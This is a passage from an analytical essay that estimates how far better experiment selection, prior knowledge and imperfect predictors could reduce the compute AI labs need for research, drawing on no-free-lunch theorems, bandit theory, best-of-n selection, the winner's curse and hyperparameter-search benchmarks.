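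The lower bounds are worst-case results. Every method does badly on some surface in the class, but the surfaces that labs encounter may be much easier. For example, if only two of 20 settings affect the result, and the lab knows which two, it only has to search two dimensions.

### Which research problems resemble which case

Finding a stable learning rate, or the smallest dataset that reaches a target score, resembles the threshold problem. The lab knows the direction of the effect, and it can average out the noise by repeating runs unless it wants the exact boundary. Choosing experiments well saves a very large number of them on such problems. Binary search is easy, so labs have probably made much of this saving already, and an AI system that searched perfectly would add little.

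Adjusting a few numerical settings is a smooth problem with few dimensions, and a method that learns from neighbouring results can save a lot of compute here too. Adjusting the proportions of 20 data sources together is much harder, unless researchers can find out which sources matter. Choosing between three finished recipes before a large training run is a best-arm problem, and most of the possible saving comes from accepting a recipe that is nearly as good as the best.

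The search for a new architecture or training method is closest to the coin problem, and it matters most to the dispute about fast AI progress. But few new ideas are unrelated to older ones. Suppose that ideas come in families of 20, that all the members of a family succeed or fail together, and that 2% of families are good. A lab that recognises the families can test one member of each. The coin bound then applies to families, so the lab still needs at least about 2,300 runs to find a good one. Finding it gives the lab 20 good ideas, at roughly 115 runs per idea before any further checks.

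That saving cannot exceed a factor of 20, the size of a family. For the saving to keep growing, the lab would have to keep discovering regularities that tie more ideas together, which the bounds don't rule out. They also allow for a good predictor, because they limit only what a searcher can learn from the trials themselves. If a predictor raised the share of good ideas among those tested from 2% to 20%, the explicit bound of Malloy and colleagues would fall from about 2,270 runs to about 290, a factor of nearly eight. The reduction is smaller than the tenfold rise in the share because the part of the bound that covers confirming a good idea would fall by less than half. The predictor would need a prior, meaning information from somewhere other than these trials.

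## No-free-lunch theorems and the value of prior knowledge

A lab with no prior has no reason to test one idea before another. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a formal version of this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered a finite set of options and an objective function that assigns each option one of a finite number of values. A searcher can learn an option's value only by testing it. They proved that all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions, weighted equally.

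Igel and Toussaint state the no-free-lunch theorem exactly in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let Y(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that method a finds in its first m tests on function f, and let c be any rule for scoring that sequence, such as taking the best value found. Then for any two methods a and b, any m and any score k, the number of functions with c(Y(f, m, a)) = k equals the number with c(Y(f, m, b)) = k. The two methods therefore have the same distribution of scores across functions, and so the same average.

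### A world with three ideas

Suppose there are three ideas, A, B and C, each of which either works or fails. This gives eight possible worlds. One lab always tests A and then B. A second lab tests B first, then A if B worked or C if B failed.

| Ideas that work | First lab's two results | Second lab's two results |
|---|---|---|
| None | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| A | work, fail | fail, fail |
| B | fail, work | work, fail |
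| C | fail, fail | fail, work |
| A and B | work, work | work, work |
| A and C | work, fail | fail, work |
| B and C | fail, work | work, fail |
| All three | work, work | work, work |

Each lab gets each of the four possible pairs of results in two of the eight worlds, and finds a working idea in six. Adapting gains nothing because an untested idea works in half of the worlds that remain possible, whatever the lab has seen so far. For the same reason, Wolpert and Macready note, a method that moves towards better results does no better on average than one that moves towards worse results.

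Giving every world equal weight also means that, on average, half of all ideas work. A lab would then need only about two random tests per insight, so this average describes a field very unlike machine learning.

### When the theorem applies

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the options always gives a function in the set. The three worlds in which exactly one idea works form such a set, and every method needs two tests on average to find the working idea. If the lab learns that C never works, two worlds remain and the set is no longer closed. Testing A and B first then takes 1.5 tests on average, while starting with C takes 2.5.

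Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other are equally likely. This condition is much easier to meet than the original one. A lab meets it exactly if it knows that 2% of its ideas are good but has no information that distinguishes one idea from another. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) points out that even knowing how many untested options have each value doesn't help, because every arrangement of those values is still equally likely. A lab can therefore use the base rate to estimate how long its search will take, but not to choose what to test next.

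Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With three options and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed. With ten options, 2,047 are closed, out of about 10^308. This counting argument is weak on its own, because research problems aren't drawn at random from the possible sets. Igel and Toussaint give a better argument, that a set isn't closed if neighbouring options, such as two similar learning rates, can never differ by the full range of values. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives another example, problems whose total value is a sum of terms that each depend on two variables. Tuning training settings that interact only in pairs would be a problem of this kind. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

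The theorem therefore sets no limit on how much a lab can save, but it does rule out savings from cleverness alone. Wolpert and Macready show that a method's expected performance depends on how well it matches the probability distribution over the problems it faces. They also show that a problem's structure helps only if the searcher knows what it is and uses it.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies the theorems to track records. Suppose Professor Smith has usually chosen better search methods than Professor Jones. Without an assumption about which problems are likely, Smith's record is no evidence that she will do better next time, even if Jones chooses at random. The same would be true of a researcher or AI system with a long record of picking good experiments.

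This argument gives little support to scepticism about prediction, though, because it would undermine experiments just as thoroughly. If all functions were equally likely, a test on a small model would be no guide to a large one, and this week's results would be no guide to next week's. Labs that run ablations already assume that research problems have structure, but it is still unclear how much of that structure a predictor can learn.

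### Simplicity as a prior

Nearly all of the functions in the uniform average have no pattern. For 1,000 ideas that each work or fail, there are 2^1000 possible functions but fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one function in 2^900 can be computed by a program that short. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the common objection that the average includes many unnatural functions that would never come up in a real problem.

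In *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, Streeter (2003) proved that the no-free-lunch theorem fails when every function in a set has a sufficiently short description. It also fails under a Solomonoff-Levin prior, which weights each function by the chance that a random computer program would produce it, and so favours functions with short programs.

Lattimore and Hutter argued in 2013 that a prior of this kind could work for every problem of interest, without special knowledge of each field. Goldblum and colleagues added evidence in 2023 when they found that even untrained language models with random parameters tend to produce simple sequences, and that neural networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields. If real problems also tend to be simple, this helps explain why a few general methods work on so many of them.

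Wolpert replies that such work assumes a particular prior and then shows that some methods do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem. He is right about the logic, but assuming that prior still seems much more reasonable than averaging uniformly.

The bigger problem for choosing experiments is that a simplicity prior gives a lab little basis for predicting which ideas will work. "Every optimiser of this type works" is about as simple a pattern as "every optimiser of this type fails". A lab with this prior expects related ideas to give related results, so each test gives it information about untested ideas, but the lab still has to run a test to find out which pattern holds.

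The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes any description's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a large dataset. For ideas that each take a few lines of code, this change could be larger than any real difference between them. A ten-bit shift in one idea's length relative to another's changes their relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

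### What a tenfold saving costs in knowledge

The information theorist James Massey proved a bound in 1994 that puts a number on prior knowledge. Suppose exactly one idea on a list works, and the lab correctly assigns each idea i a probability q_i of being that one. The lab's uncertainty in bits is H, the sum of −q_i log₂ q_i. For 1,024 equally likely ideas, H is 10. Massey showed that if H is at least 2, the expected number of tests is at least

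2^H/4 + 1,

even if the lab tests the ideas in the best possible order.

To prove the bound, let A be the expected number of tests. The geometric distribution, in which every test has the same chance, 1/A, of being the last, has the most uncertainty of any distribution of the number of tests with that average. Its uncertainty is log₂(A − 1) + A log₂(A/(A − 1)), and the second term is at most 2 bits when A is at least 2. So H is at most log₂(A − 1) + 2, which rearranges to the bound.

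The lab needs at least 257 tests on average if it has 10 bits of uncertainty, and at least about 27 if it has 6.7 bits. A tenfold saving therefore takes about 3.3 bits of correct knowledge, a hundredfold saving 6.6 bits, and a thousandfold saving 10.

The real number of tests can be higher than these minimums. Igel and Toussaint report that, when the searcher can't tell the options apart, finding one of n good options among N takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average. For one good idea among 1,024, this gives 512.5, about twice Massey's minimum. The gap can be far wider. Suppose a lab is 99% sure of one idea and spreads the other 1% evenly over a million others. The lab's uncertainty is only 0.28 bits, but it needs about 5,000 tests on average, because one time in 100 it has to search the million others.

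Compounding savings can also be described in bits. To halve the number of tests per insight with each generation of models, as the hypothetical Lab B does, a lab needs one more bit of knowledge about each search than it had in the previous generation. If 5% of ideas are good, it reaches the limit of one test per insight after about 4.3 bits.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Theory can rule out ideas before anybody tests them. A calculation showing that three-quarters of a list of equally promising ideas can't work provides two bits of information. Published results can also rule out ideas, and consulting them takes much less compute than running the experiments again. But researchers already use theory and the literature to discard ideas, so a new predictor saves compute only if it adds knowledge that they lack or don't apply. Language models trained on the literature might add such knowledge,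 and researchers have begun to measure how well these models predict results.

A lab can also learn from its own experiments, but this uses compute. If one test in 20 succeeds, a result recorded only as "worked" or "failed" provides at most 0.29 bits of information. Learning which tenth of the ideas contains all the good ones takes 3.3 bits, and so at least 12 tests. Suppose a lab learns this in 12 tests and then needs two tests per insight instead of 20. If it uses the knowledge for one insight, it runs 14 tests in all and saves a factor of only 1.4. If the knowledge holds for the next 50 insights, the lab averages 2.24 tests for each and saves a factor of nearly nine. The saving depends heavily on how long the knowledge stays true as the field changes.

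Labs can learn faster than this by recording how much each change helped, choosing tests whose outcomes are harder to predict, and using results from related experiments. *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations* (Atsidakou et al., 2022) studies a bandit problem in which trying one arm also gives a noisy reading of the others. The best estimate of an arm's value weights each reading by one over its noise variance. If the noise in a small run's measurement of a change has three times the standard deviation of a large run's, averaging nine small runs gives as precise an estimate as one large run.

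In such a problem, it can be worth trying an arm that has no value of its own. Atsidakou and colleagues give the example of an arm that always gives zero reward but reveals the rewards of all the others. An AI lab's equivalent would be a diagnostic run that can't improve the model but helps rank the next 50 ideas.

Their model assumes that the searcher knows in advance how noisy each reading is, and that the readings are right on average. Labs can't be sure of either. If a technique fails on small models but works on large ones, more small runs will only make a lab more confident, wrongly, that it fails on large ones too.

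### The cost of a wrong prior

How much harm a wrong prior does depends on whether the lab is willing to abandon it. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 ideas works, and a predictor picks 100 favourites for the lab to test first. If the working idea is among them, the lab needs 50.5 tests on average to find it. If it isn't, the lab needs 550.5, only 10% more than the 500.5 it would need with no predictor. But in that second case, a lab that tests only the favourites will never find the idea.

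A bad ranking can do more harm when good ideas are common. With 50 good ideas among 1,000, random testing finds one after about 20 tests. If a predictor ranked all 50 at the bottom, the lab would need 951 tests. The lab can limit this harm by alternating between the predictor's next choice and a random one. It then needs at most about twice as many tests as the better of the two approaches alone.

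Bandit theorists have studied this kind of insurance. They usually measure regret, the total a chooser loses over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. Regret is a better measure for decisions that a lab makes repeatedly, such as which data recipe to use for each new model, than for a search for one good idea.

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) includes a bandit problem where the chooser starts with a predicted value for each of A arms. Suppose the chooser always picks the arm with the highest prediction. If the predictions are exact except that the best arm's is far too low, the chooser picks the second-best arm forever, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Overrated arms do less damage, because the chooser tries them and discovers the error. A lab that relies on its predictor therefore risks losing more by underrating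 good ideas than by overrating bad ones.

They solve this by ignoring the predictions and exploring for an initial share λ of the rounds. If the prediction for the best arm is at least as high as its true value, regret is on the order of √(GT) + √(λAT), where G is the number of other arms whose predictions are also at least as high as that true value. If the predictions are arbitrarily bad, regret is at most on the order of √(AT/λ).

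With 1,000 arms, a million rounds, ten misleading predictions and a λ of 1%, good predictions reduce regret from about 32,000 to about 6,300, a factor of five, leaving out constants and logarithms. Bad predictions raise it to at most 316,000, a factor of ten. A larger λ would reduce both the gain and the risk.

### When hints help less

In *Taking a hint*, Wei, Luo and Agarwal (2020) examined how regret falls as predictions improve. In their version, the chooser gets a new prediction for every arm in every round. The total error, E, is the sum of each round's largest squared error. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret can fall from order √T to order √E, even if the chooser doesn't know E.

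Predictions help much less in a contextual bandit problem, where the best arm depends on the situation. AI research is often like this, since the best training method can depend on the model's size or its data. Wei and colleagues proved that, over T rounds with total prediction error E, worst-case regret is then at least on the order of the smaller of √T and √E × T^(1/4). The table shows the orders of magnitude for a million rounds, where regret without predictions is about 1,000.

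| Total error (E) | Ordinary bandit | Contextual, E known | Contextual, E unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last column uses the guarantee for a method that works without knowing E. When the error is 1,000 or more, this guarantee is worse than the one for ignoring the predictions. Wei and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable in contextual problems, where no method can do better than order √T when predictions are perfect and also keep the √T guarantee when they are poor.

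Having to choose among many predictors also adds regret. In an ordinary bandit problem, this added regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors, but in a contextual one it can grow in direct proportion to the number. In a contextual problem with a million rounds and about 1,000 predictors, the worst-case regret is no better than with no predictors, even if one of them is perfect. A lab with hundreds of AI advisers could therefore lose much of their benefit while finding out which one to trust.

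Noise makes low values of E hard to reach. Golowich and Moitra point out that per-round results of this kind require predictions that track the random part of each outcome. Even a predictor that knew every idea's true average effect would build up error in every noisy run. Their own guarantee requires only one set of predictions, about the averages, which is closer to what a research predictor could supply.

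Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, studied hints that are always correct but limited in number. In k of the T rounds, the chooser may ask which arm will do best in that round. If the arms' rewards are independent, regret falls to the order of T/k once k exceeds √T. With a million rounds and 10,000 hints, regret is about 100, compared with about 1,000 without hints. If the arms' rewards in a round are correlated, the worst-case regret is still about 995.

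In the paper's example for the correlated case, the best arm in any round is equally likely to be either of two arms. One arm is better on average only because it loses by less when it loses. The answers to the queries look the same whichever arm is better, so the chooser can learn which one is better only from the rounds without queries. A lab in that position could ask which of two recipes would win each of its next 10,000 runs and still not know which one to adopt.

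## Ranking many ideas with an imperfect predictor

The simplest way to use a predictor is to generate n ideas, score them all, and test only the one with the highest score. This uses thought in place of experiments. The gain depends on the number of ideas, how much they differ in value, and the predictor's accuracy, r, which is the correlation between its scores and the ideas' true values.

### Best of n

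Suppose that quality and scores both follow bell curves, measured so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. An idea's quality is then r times its score, plus a remainder that averages zero whatever the score. The remainder doesn't affect which idea the lab picks, so the expected quality of the top-scoring idea is

r × M(n),

where M(n) is the expected highest of n draws from the standard bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the highest draw becomes

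M(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. Any of the n draws can be the highest, and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The result is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

A few research ideas are probably worth far more than the rest, so a lognormal distribution describes their value better than a bell curve. If the natural log of value has a standard deviation of 1, each extra standard deviation of quality multiplies an idea's value by e, or about 2.7. Choosing the top-scoring idea then multiplies the typical (geometric mean) value of the tested idea by e^(r × M(n)).

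| Ideas ranked (n) | M(n) | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.9 | Gain with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 25.6 |

For 1,000 ideas, the ordinary average rises by a smaller factor, about 4.5 at r = 0.5 and 13 at r = 0.9, because the average for untested ideas already includes a few excellent ones.

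Each extra idea adds less than the one before. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper limit on M(n), and doubling that limit requires raising n to the fourth power. A better predictor increases the gain for any number of ideas. With ten ideas, improving r from 0.5 to 0.9 helps as much as ranking more than 200 ideas with r at 0.5. With 1,000 ideas, the same improvement helps as much as ranking about 200 million. Drug developers face the same trade-off when they choose between scoring more molecules and scoring them more accurately.

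Scoring ideas with a language model also uses compute. If scoring one idea takes a thousandth of the compute of a test, scoring 1,000 ideas doubles the compute used in each round. At r = 0.5, the lab gets the most value per unit of compute by scoring about 200 ideas, a gain of 3.3 times.

The same model gives the number of tests needed per insight. Suppose the best 2% of ideas are insights, so random testing takes an average of 50 tests to find one. At r = 0.5, testing only the top idea from each fresh batch reduces this to about 12.5 tests with batches of 10, 5.4 with batches of 100, and 3.2 with batches of 1,000. At r = 0.9, 95% of the ideas chosen from batches of 1,000 would be insights, so the number of tests would fall by close to the maximum factor of 1/p, which is 50 here.

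The chosen idea usually isn't the best in its batch. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a predictor needs an r of about 0.78 to have a 50% chance of ranking the best of ten ideas first, and about 0.91 for the best of 100. For any r below 1, this chance falls towards 1/n as n grows, even though the expected quality of the chosen idea keeps rising. So a predictor that misses the best idea may still save a lot of compute.

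### How the tail changes the returns

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows how the value of the best of K independent ideas grows with K. The next idea has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far, whatever the distribution. The likely size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how common extremely high values are.

The table applies this to a perfect predictor. The last column shows how much the top idea's value increases when a lab ranks 10,000 ideas instead of 100.

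| Distribution of idea values | Growth of the top value, leaving out constants | Increase from 100 to 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | √(log n) | 1.5 times |
| Exponential | log n | 1.9 times |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | e^√(log n) | 3.8 times |
| Power law, exponent 2 | √n | 10 times |

If the value of ideas follows a power law with exponent β, the value of the best of n ideas grows as n^(1/β). At an exponent of 2, every hundredfold increase in the number of ideas multiplies the best value by ten, however many ideas the lab already has. One researcher told Forethought that the value of experiments does follow a power law. If that is right, ranking more ideas with a very accurate predictor would keep raising the value of the chosen experiment at a scale where the other distributions yield little more.

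Jones doubts that ideas in the economy as a whole have such a heavy tail. If they did, a constant flow of record-breaking ideas would sustain steady exponential growth, whereas thinner tails require a growing flow. The US granted roughly 40,000 patents to domestic inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a power law, but by 2019 the figure was 186,000. Counts of breakthrough patents and academic papers have also risen. Jones acknowledges that these measures are imperfect, partly because patent law has changed. AI research could also differ from the rest of the economy, but the evidence is still a reason not to assume a power law.

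### The winner's curse

The idea with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be inflated by luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option should, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth zero.

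The effect is large for a mediocre predictor. If r is 0.5 and the estimates are unbiased, the best-looking of 100 ideas appears to be 5.0 standard deviations above average but is only about 1.25 above. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the chooser would have expected without it. Here the correction multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by r², or a quarter.

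This correction can change the ranking only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar kind of idea has an estimate of 2, with an error variance equal to the variance in true quality. An unfamiliar kind has an estimate of 3, with four times that error variance. The corrected estimates are 1.0 and 0.6, so the lab should test the familiar idea first.

Selection can still help when the chosen idea falls short of its score. In the bell-curve model, the chosen idea keeps getting better as n grows, though more slowly than its score does. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which are predictors that score a language model's answers, and found that true scores fell under heavy selection. Bell-curve noise that is independent of true quality can't explain that fall.

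One possible explanation is that extreme errors are more common than a bell curve implies. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a chooser accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. They assumed errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value of the accepted options falls to the average for all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

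In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derived corresponding results for choosing the best of n options when true values are bounded. With bell-curve errors, the true value of the chosen option approaches the best possible value as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, it levels off below that value. With even heavier-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average. It can even be worse than that of a random choice if the errors are largest for poor options, because poor options then get most of the highest scores.

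This problem can occur even when overall accuracy is high. Gui and colleagues point out that when n is 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. In one of their simulations, selection failed even though the predictor's ranking accuracy reached 0.828.

A small rate of gross errors can cause such a failure. Suppose a predictor with an r of 0.5 works normally on 99% of ideas but gives an enormous score to a random 1%, perhaps because it misreads them. The errors affect only about 2% of random pairs of ideas, so a test that compared pairs might not reveal them. But a batch of 100 ideas contains at least one overscored idea 63% of the time, and the lab then picks an overscored idea, whose expected quality is only average. The typical gain peaks at about 2.1 times with a little over 20 ideas, falls to 1.6 with 100, and almost disappears with 1,000.

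Evidence from existing predictors is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, though they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on language models' answers to questions in several fields and found few failures, all in code generation. However, they used batches of 32 answers per question, and they warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of options tested. Reward models also judge finished answers, which may be easier than judging untested research ideas.

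A lab tests the idea it picks, a protection that users of reward models often lack. If the top idea fails because the predictor made a gross error in scoring it, the lab can test the next one. In the example with 100 ideas, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the top three was scored without a gross error. The winner's curse then wastes only a few tests, as long as the lab doesn't trust the scores enough to skip testing.

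### Unfamiliar ideas and near-duplicates

The model assumes r stays the same for every idea, but a predictor learns from past ideas and may predict the value of new kinds poorly. Research taste also goes out of date, and Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* argues that this can happen very quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.25, ranking 1,000 ideas would multiply the typical value by only 2.2, no more than ranking ten ideas does at r = 0.5.

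The ideas that differ most from past work may include the most valuable ones, but past work provides the least evidence for predicting their value. A lab that sticks to familiar ideas keeps r high but may miss the most valuable ones.

Ideas from one source also tend to resemble each other. If any two ideas in a batch have a correlation of ρ in both quality and score, the expected gain in quality falls from r × M(n) to r × √(1 − ρ) × M(n). The part they share raises or lowers every idea in the batch equally, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. With a ρ of 0.5, selecting from 1,000 ideas gains no more than selecting from about 56 independent ones. An AI system that produces thousands of variations on a theme therefore adds much less than the same number of independent ideas would, and asking it for more varied ideas may help more than asking for a larger number.

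### The returns to thinking longer

Sourbut is sceptical that an AI system could make up for scarce compute by thinking for a very long time before each experiment. He uses a naive model in which thinking about experiment design means generating more proposals and trying to pick the best. He argues that, for most sensible distributions of ideas, the returns to thinking longer are worse than logarithmic.

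This holds when quality follows a bell curve, since M(n) grows only as √(log n), but it isn't always true of value. Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 triples log n. With lognormal values, the typical gain grows by a factor of 2.3 at r = 0.5, which is slower than logarithmic, but by 4.6 at r = 0.9, which is faster. With a power law and a perfect predictor, it grows much faster than logarithmically. His conclusion is therefore most convincing for mediocre predictors and ideas of fairly similar value.

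Sourbut also points out that real reasoning has a memory, so a researcher can refine an earlier proposal or branch off from it, which may work better than starting again. His essay compares proposing and judging ideas to the skills of a chef and a food critic, who can improve recipes by working together.

Whether refinement beats ranking depends on how well the critic can compare similar versions. Suppose a lab starts from an ordinary idea, writes ten variants whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, and keeps the one with the highest score. It does this for ten rounds, starting each new round from the last winner. If the critic's scores correlate with quality at r = 0.5 among the variants, the typical value rises tenfold after 100 variants, compared with 3.5-fold for ranking 100 unrelated ideas.

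But a predictor with an r of 0.5 across all ideas makes errors far larger than the differences between these variants. If its errors on the variants are just as large and independent of each other, r among them is only 0.17, and the lab gains a factor of 2.2, less than it would gain from ranking unrelated ideas. If the predictor makes the same error on every variant, the error cancels out and refinement works very well. I think how well refinement works is the more important question about long deliberation, because the naive model leaves out most of what good researchers do when they think.

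### Taste as the best of T

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included best-of-n selection in *Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished early draft of code that simulates how fast AI research speeds up as AI systems take over the work. This draft is not the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the group published later.

The draft starts with a pool of 10,000 experiments and draws each one's working times and expected effect on algorithmic efficiency from lognormal distributions. A research team with taste T, where T is at least 1, chooses its next experiment by picking T experiments at random and running the one with the greatest expected effect per unit of serial working time, which excludes the time the experiment spends running.

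In effect, every team in the draft has a perfect predictor, and taste determines only how many ideas it considers. If the ratio used for ranking were lognormal with a spread of 1, raising T from 1 to 2 would multiply the typical result by about 1.8, but raising it from 50 to 100 would multiply it by only 1.3. A real team that ranked 100 ideas with an r of 0.5 would do about as well as a team in the draft with a T of 6. A team with a T of 10,000 already considers every experiment in the pool, so it cannot gain from more taste.

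The draft has no rule that raises T as AI systems improve, and its notes list varying taste as something to add. In the draft, better models speed up the design, coding and analysis of experiments but don't help teams choose better experiments. Setting a higher T would therefore represent a one-off improvement in selection that doesn't compound.

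## Measured speedups from automated search

The calculations so far assumed a value for the predictor's accuracy, but researchers have directly measured the savings from one narrow kind of selection, the choice of hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before a training run, such as the learning rate, the amount of data per step and the number of layers. Researchers can run two search programs on the same tuning problem and compare how much training each needs to reach the same result. Reported savings range from nothing to more than a hundredfold, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

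### Random search

The simplest program picks a random value for each setting from a range the researcher fixed. It trains a model with that combination of values (a configuration), scores the model on data kept out of training, and repeats. At the end it keeps the configuration that scored best.

If 5% of configurations are good enough, 59 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many settings are being tuned. Finding one of the best 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 draws. Random search therefore reaches a decent result quickly and then improves slowly. It beats a regular grid when some settings hardly matter, because nine grid runs over two settings try only three values of each, while nine random runs try nine values of each.

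### Stopping weak runs early

Random search trains every configuration to the end, even those that look hopeless after a few minutes. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, reduced this waste with a bandit method called successive halving. The approach that Aziz and colleagues recommend is based on this method. After each round, successive halving discards the worse half of the configurations and trains the rest for longer. Later versions often keep only the best third. The table shows an example with 27 configurations, where a full run takes 81 passes through the training data.

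| Round | Configurations | Passes for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The four rounds use 324 passes. Training all 27 configurations in full would use 2,187, or 6.75 times as many. If the program continues the surviving runs instead of restarting them each round, it uses 243 passes, and the saving rises to a factor of nine.

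The survivor may not be the best of the 27. A configuration with a low learning rate can start slowly and finish well, but the first round would discard it. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing how fast scores settle, nobody can rule out a configuration for certain from its early results. Still, on a classifier with 100 configurations, the method reached the same low error more than ten times sooner than training every configuration equally. On a film-rating task with 64 configurations, it was two to eight times faster.

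The shortest safe first round varies from problem to problem, so *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) runs several versions of successive halving in turn. With a maximum of 81 passes per configuration, the version at one extreme starts 81 configurations with one pass each, and the version at the other trains five configurations in full, which is plain random search. One of the versions in between follows the table above. The five versions use similar amounts of compute, so Hyperband needs about five times as much as the best version alone. In a test on handwritten digits, the version in the table did best and Hyperband came close.

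On three image datasets, Hyperband tuned eight settings of a neural network over 20 times faster than random search. Its advantage was much smaller on a collection of 117 datasets, many of them small, where random search with twice the budget outranked every other method, including Hyperband. Many of the models trained in seconds, so the time needed to start each run cancelled out most of the time saved by stopping runs early.

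In most of these experiments, the most aggressive version did better on its own than Hyperband. Aziz and colleagues later proved that one such run can match Hyperband's theoretical guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid the bad runs that early stopping would cut short. It starts with a few random runs and fits a model to their results. For each untried configuration, the model predicts a score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program combines these into a single value, runs the configuration with the highest value, and refits the model with the new result.

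A common choice for that value is expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would beat the best score so far, counting runs that don't beat it as zero. Suppose the best score is 81, and the model predicts 80 for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 78 for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.08 for A and 0.52 for B. The program runs B, despite its lower predicted score, because B has a better chance of a large gain.

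*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition for programs that tune hyperparameters. The final round had 65 teams and 60 hidden problems, all on standard machine-learning models. Each program could make 128 runs per problem, in 16 batches of eight. The organisers scaled the scores so that a single random guess averaged 0 and the best known configuration scored 100. They also ran random search for much longer to find how many runs it needed to match each program.

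The winning program, from Huawei, scored 93.5. Random search needed 15,512 runs to match it, 121 times as many as the winner used. Random search needed 21.5 times as many runs to match TuRBO, the best of the ready-made programs the organisers tested, but only 3.7 times as many to match Hyperopt, another widely available program. All of the top 20 entries used a model of past results to choose new runs.

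Most researchers were not yet making these savings. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which only 6 to 7% used anything other than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

### Starting from prior knowledge

The competition organisers hid the names of the settings so that programs couldn't reuse values that had worked on similar problems. When they reran the entries with the names visible, four teams whose programs reused such values did much better. Programs that ignored the names did about as well as before.

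A language model might supply this kind of prior for a new problem. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser based on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on eight spreadsheet-style datasets. After one run, the adviser averaged 88.7% accuracy and random search averaged 83.7%. Random search needed between 5 and 12 runs to catch up.

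But the first run always used a default configuration that a person had chosen, before the language model had proposed anything. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default, the language model led by only 0.2 percentage points after two runs, had lost its lead by the fifth run, and trailed by 0.37 points after 12. On separate test data, its proposals did not measurably improve on the default.

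Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran a test closer to the work of an AI lab. They compared nine methods for improving a language model of about 50 million parameters, using five-minute training runs. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, and they repeated everything three times. The 14 settings included the model's depth and attention pattern, so the search covered part of the architecture. They scored each trained model by how many bits it needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

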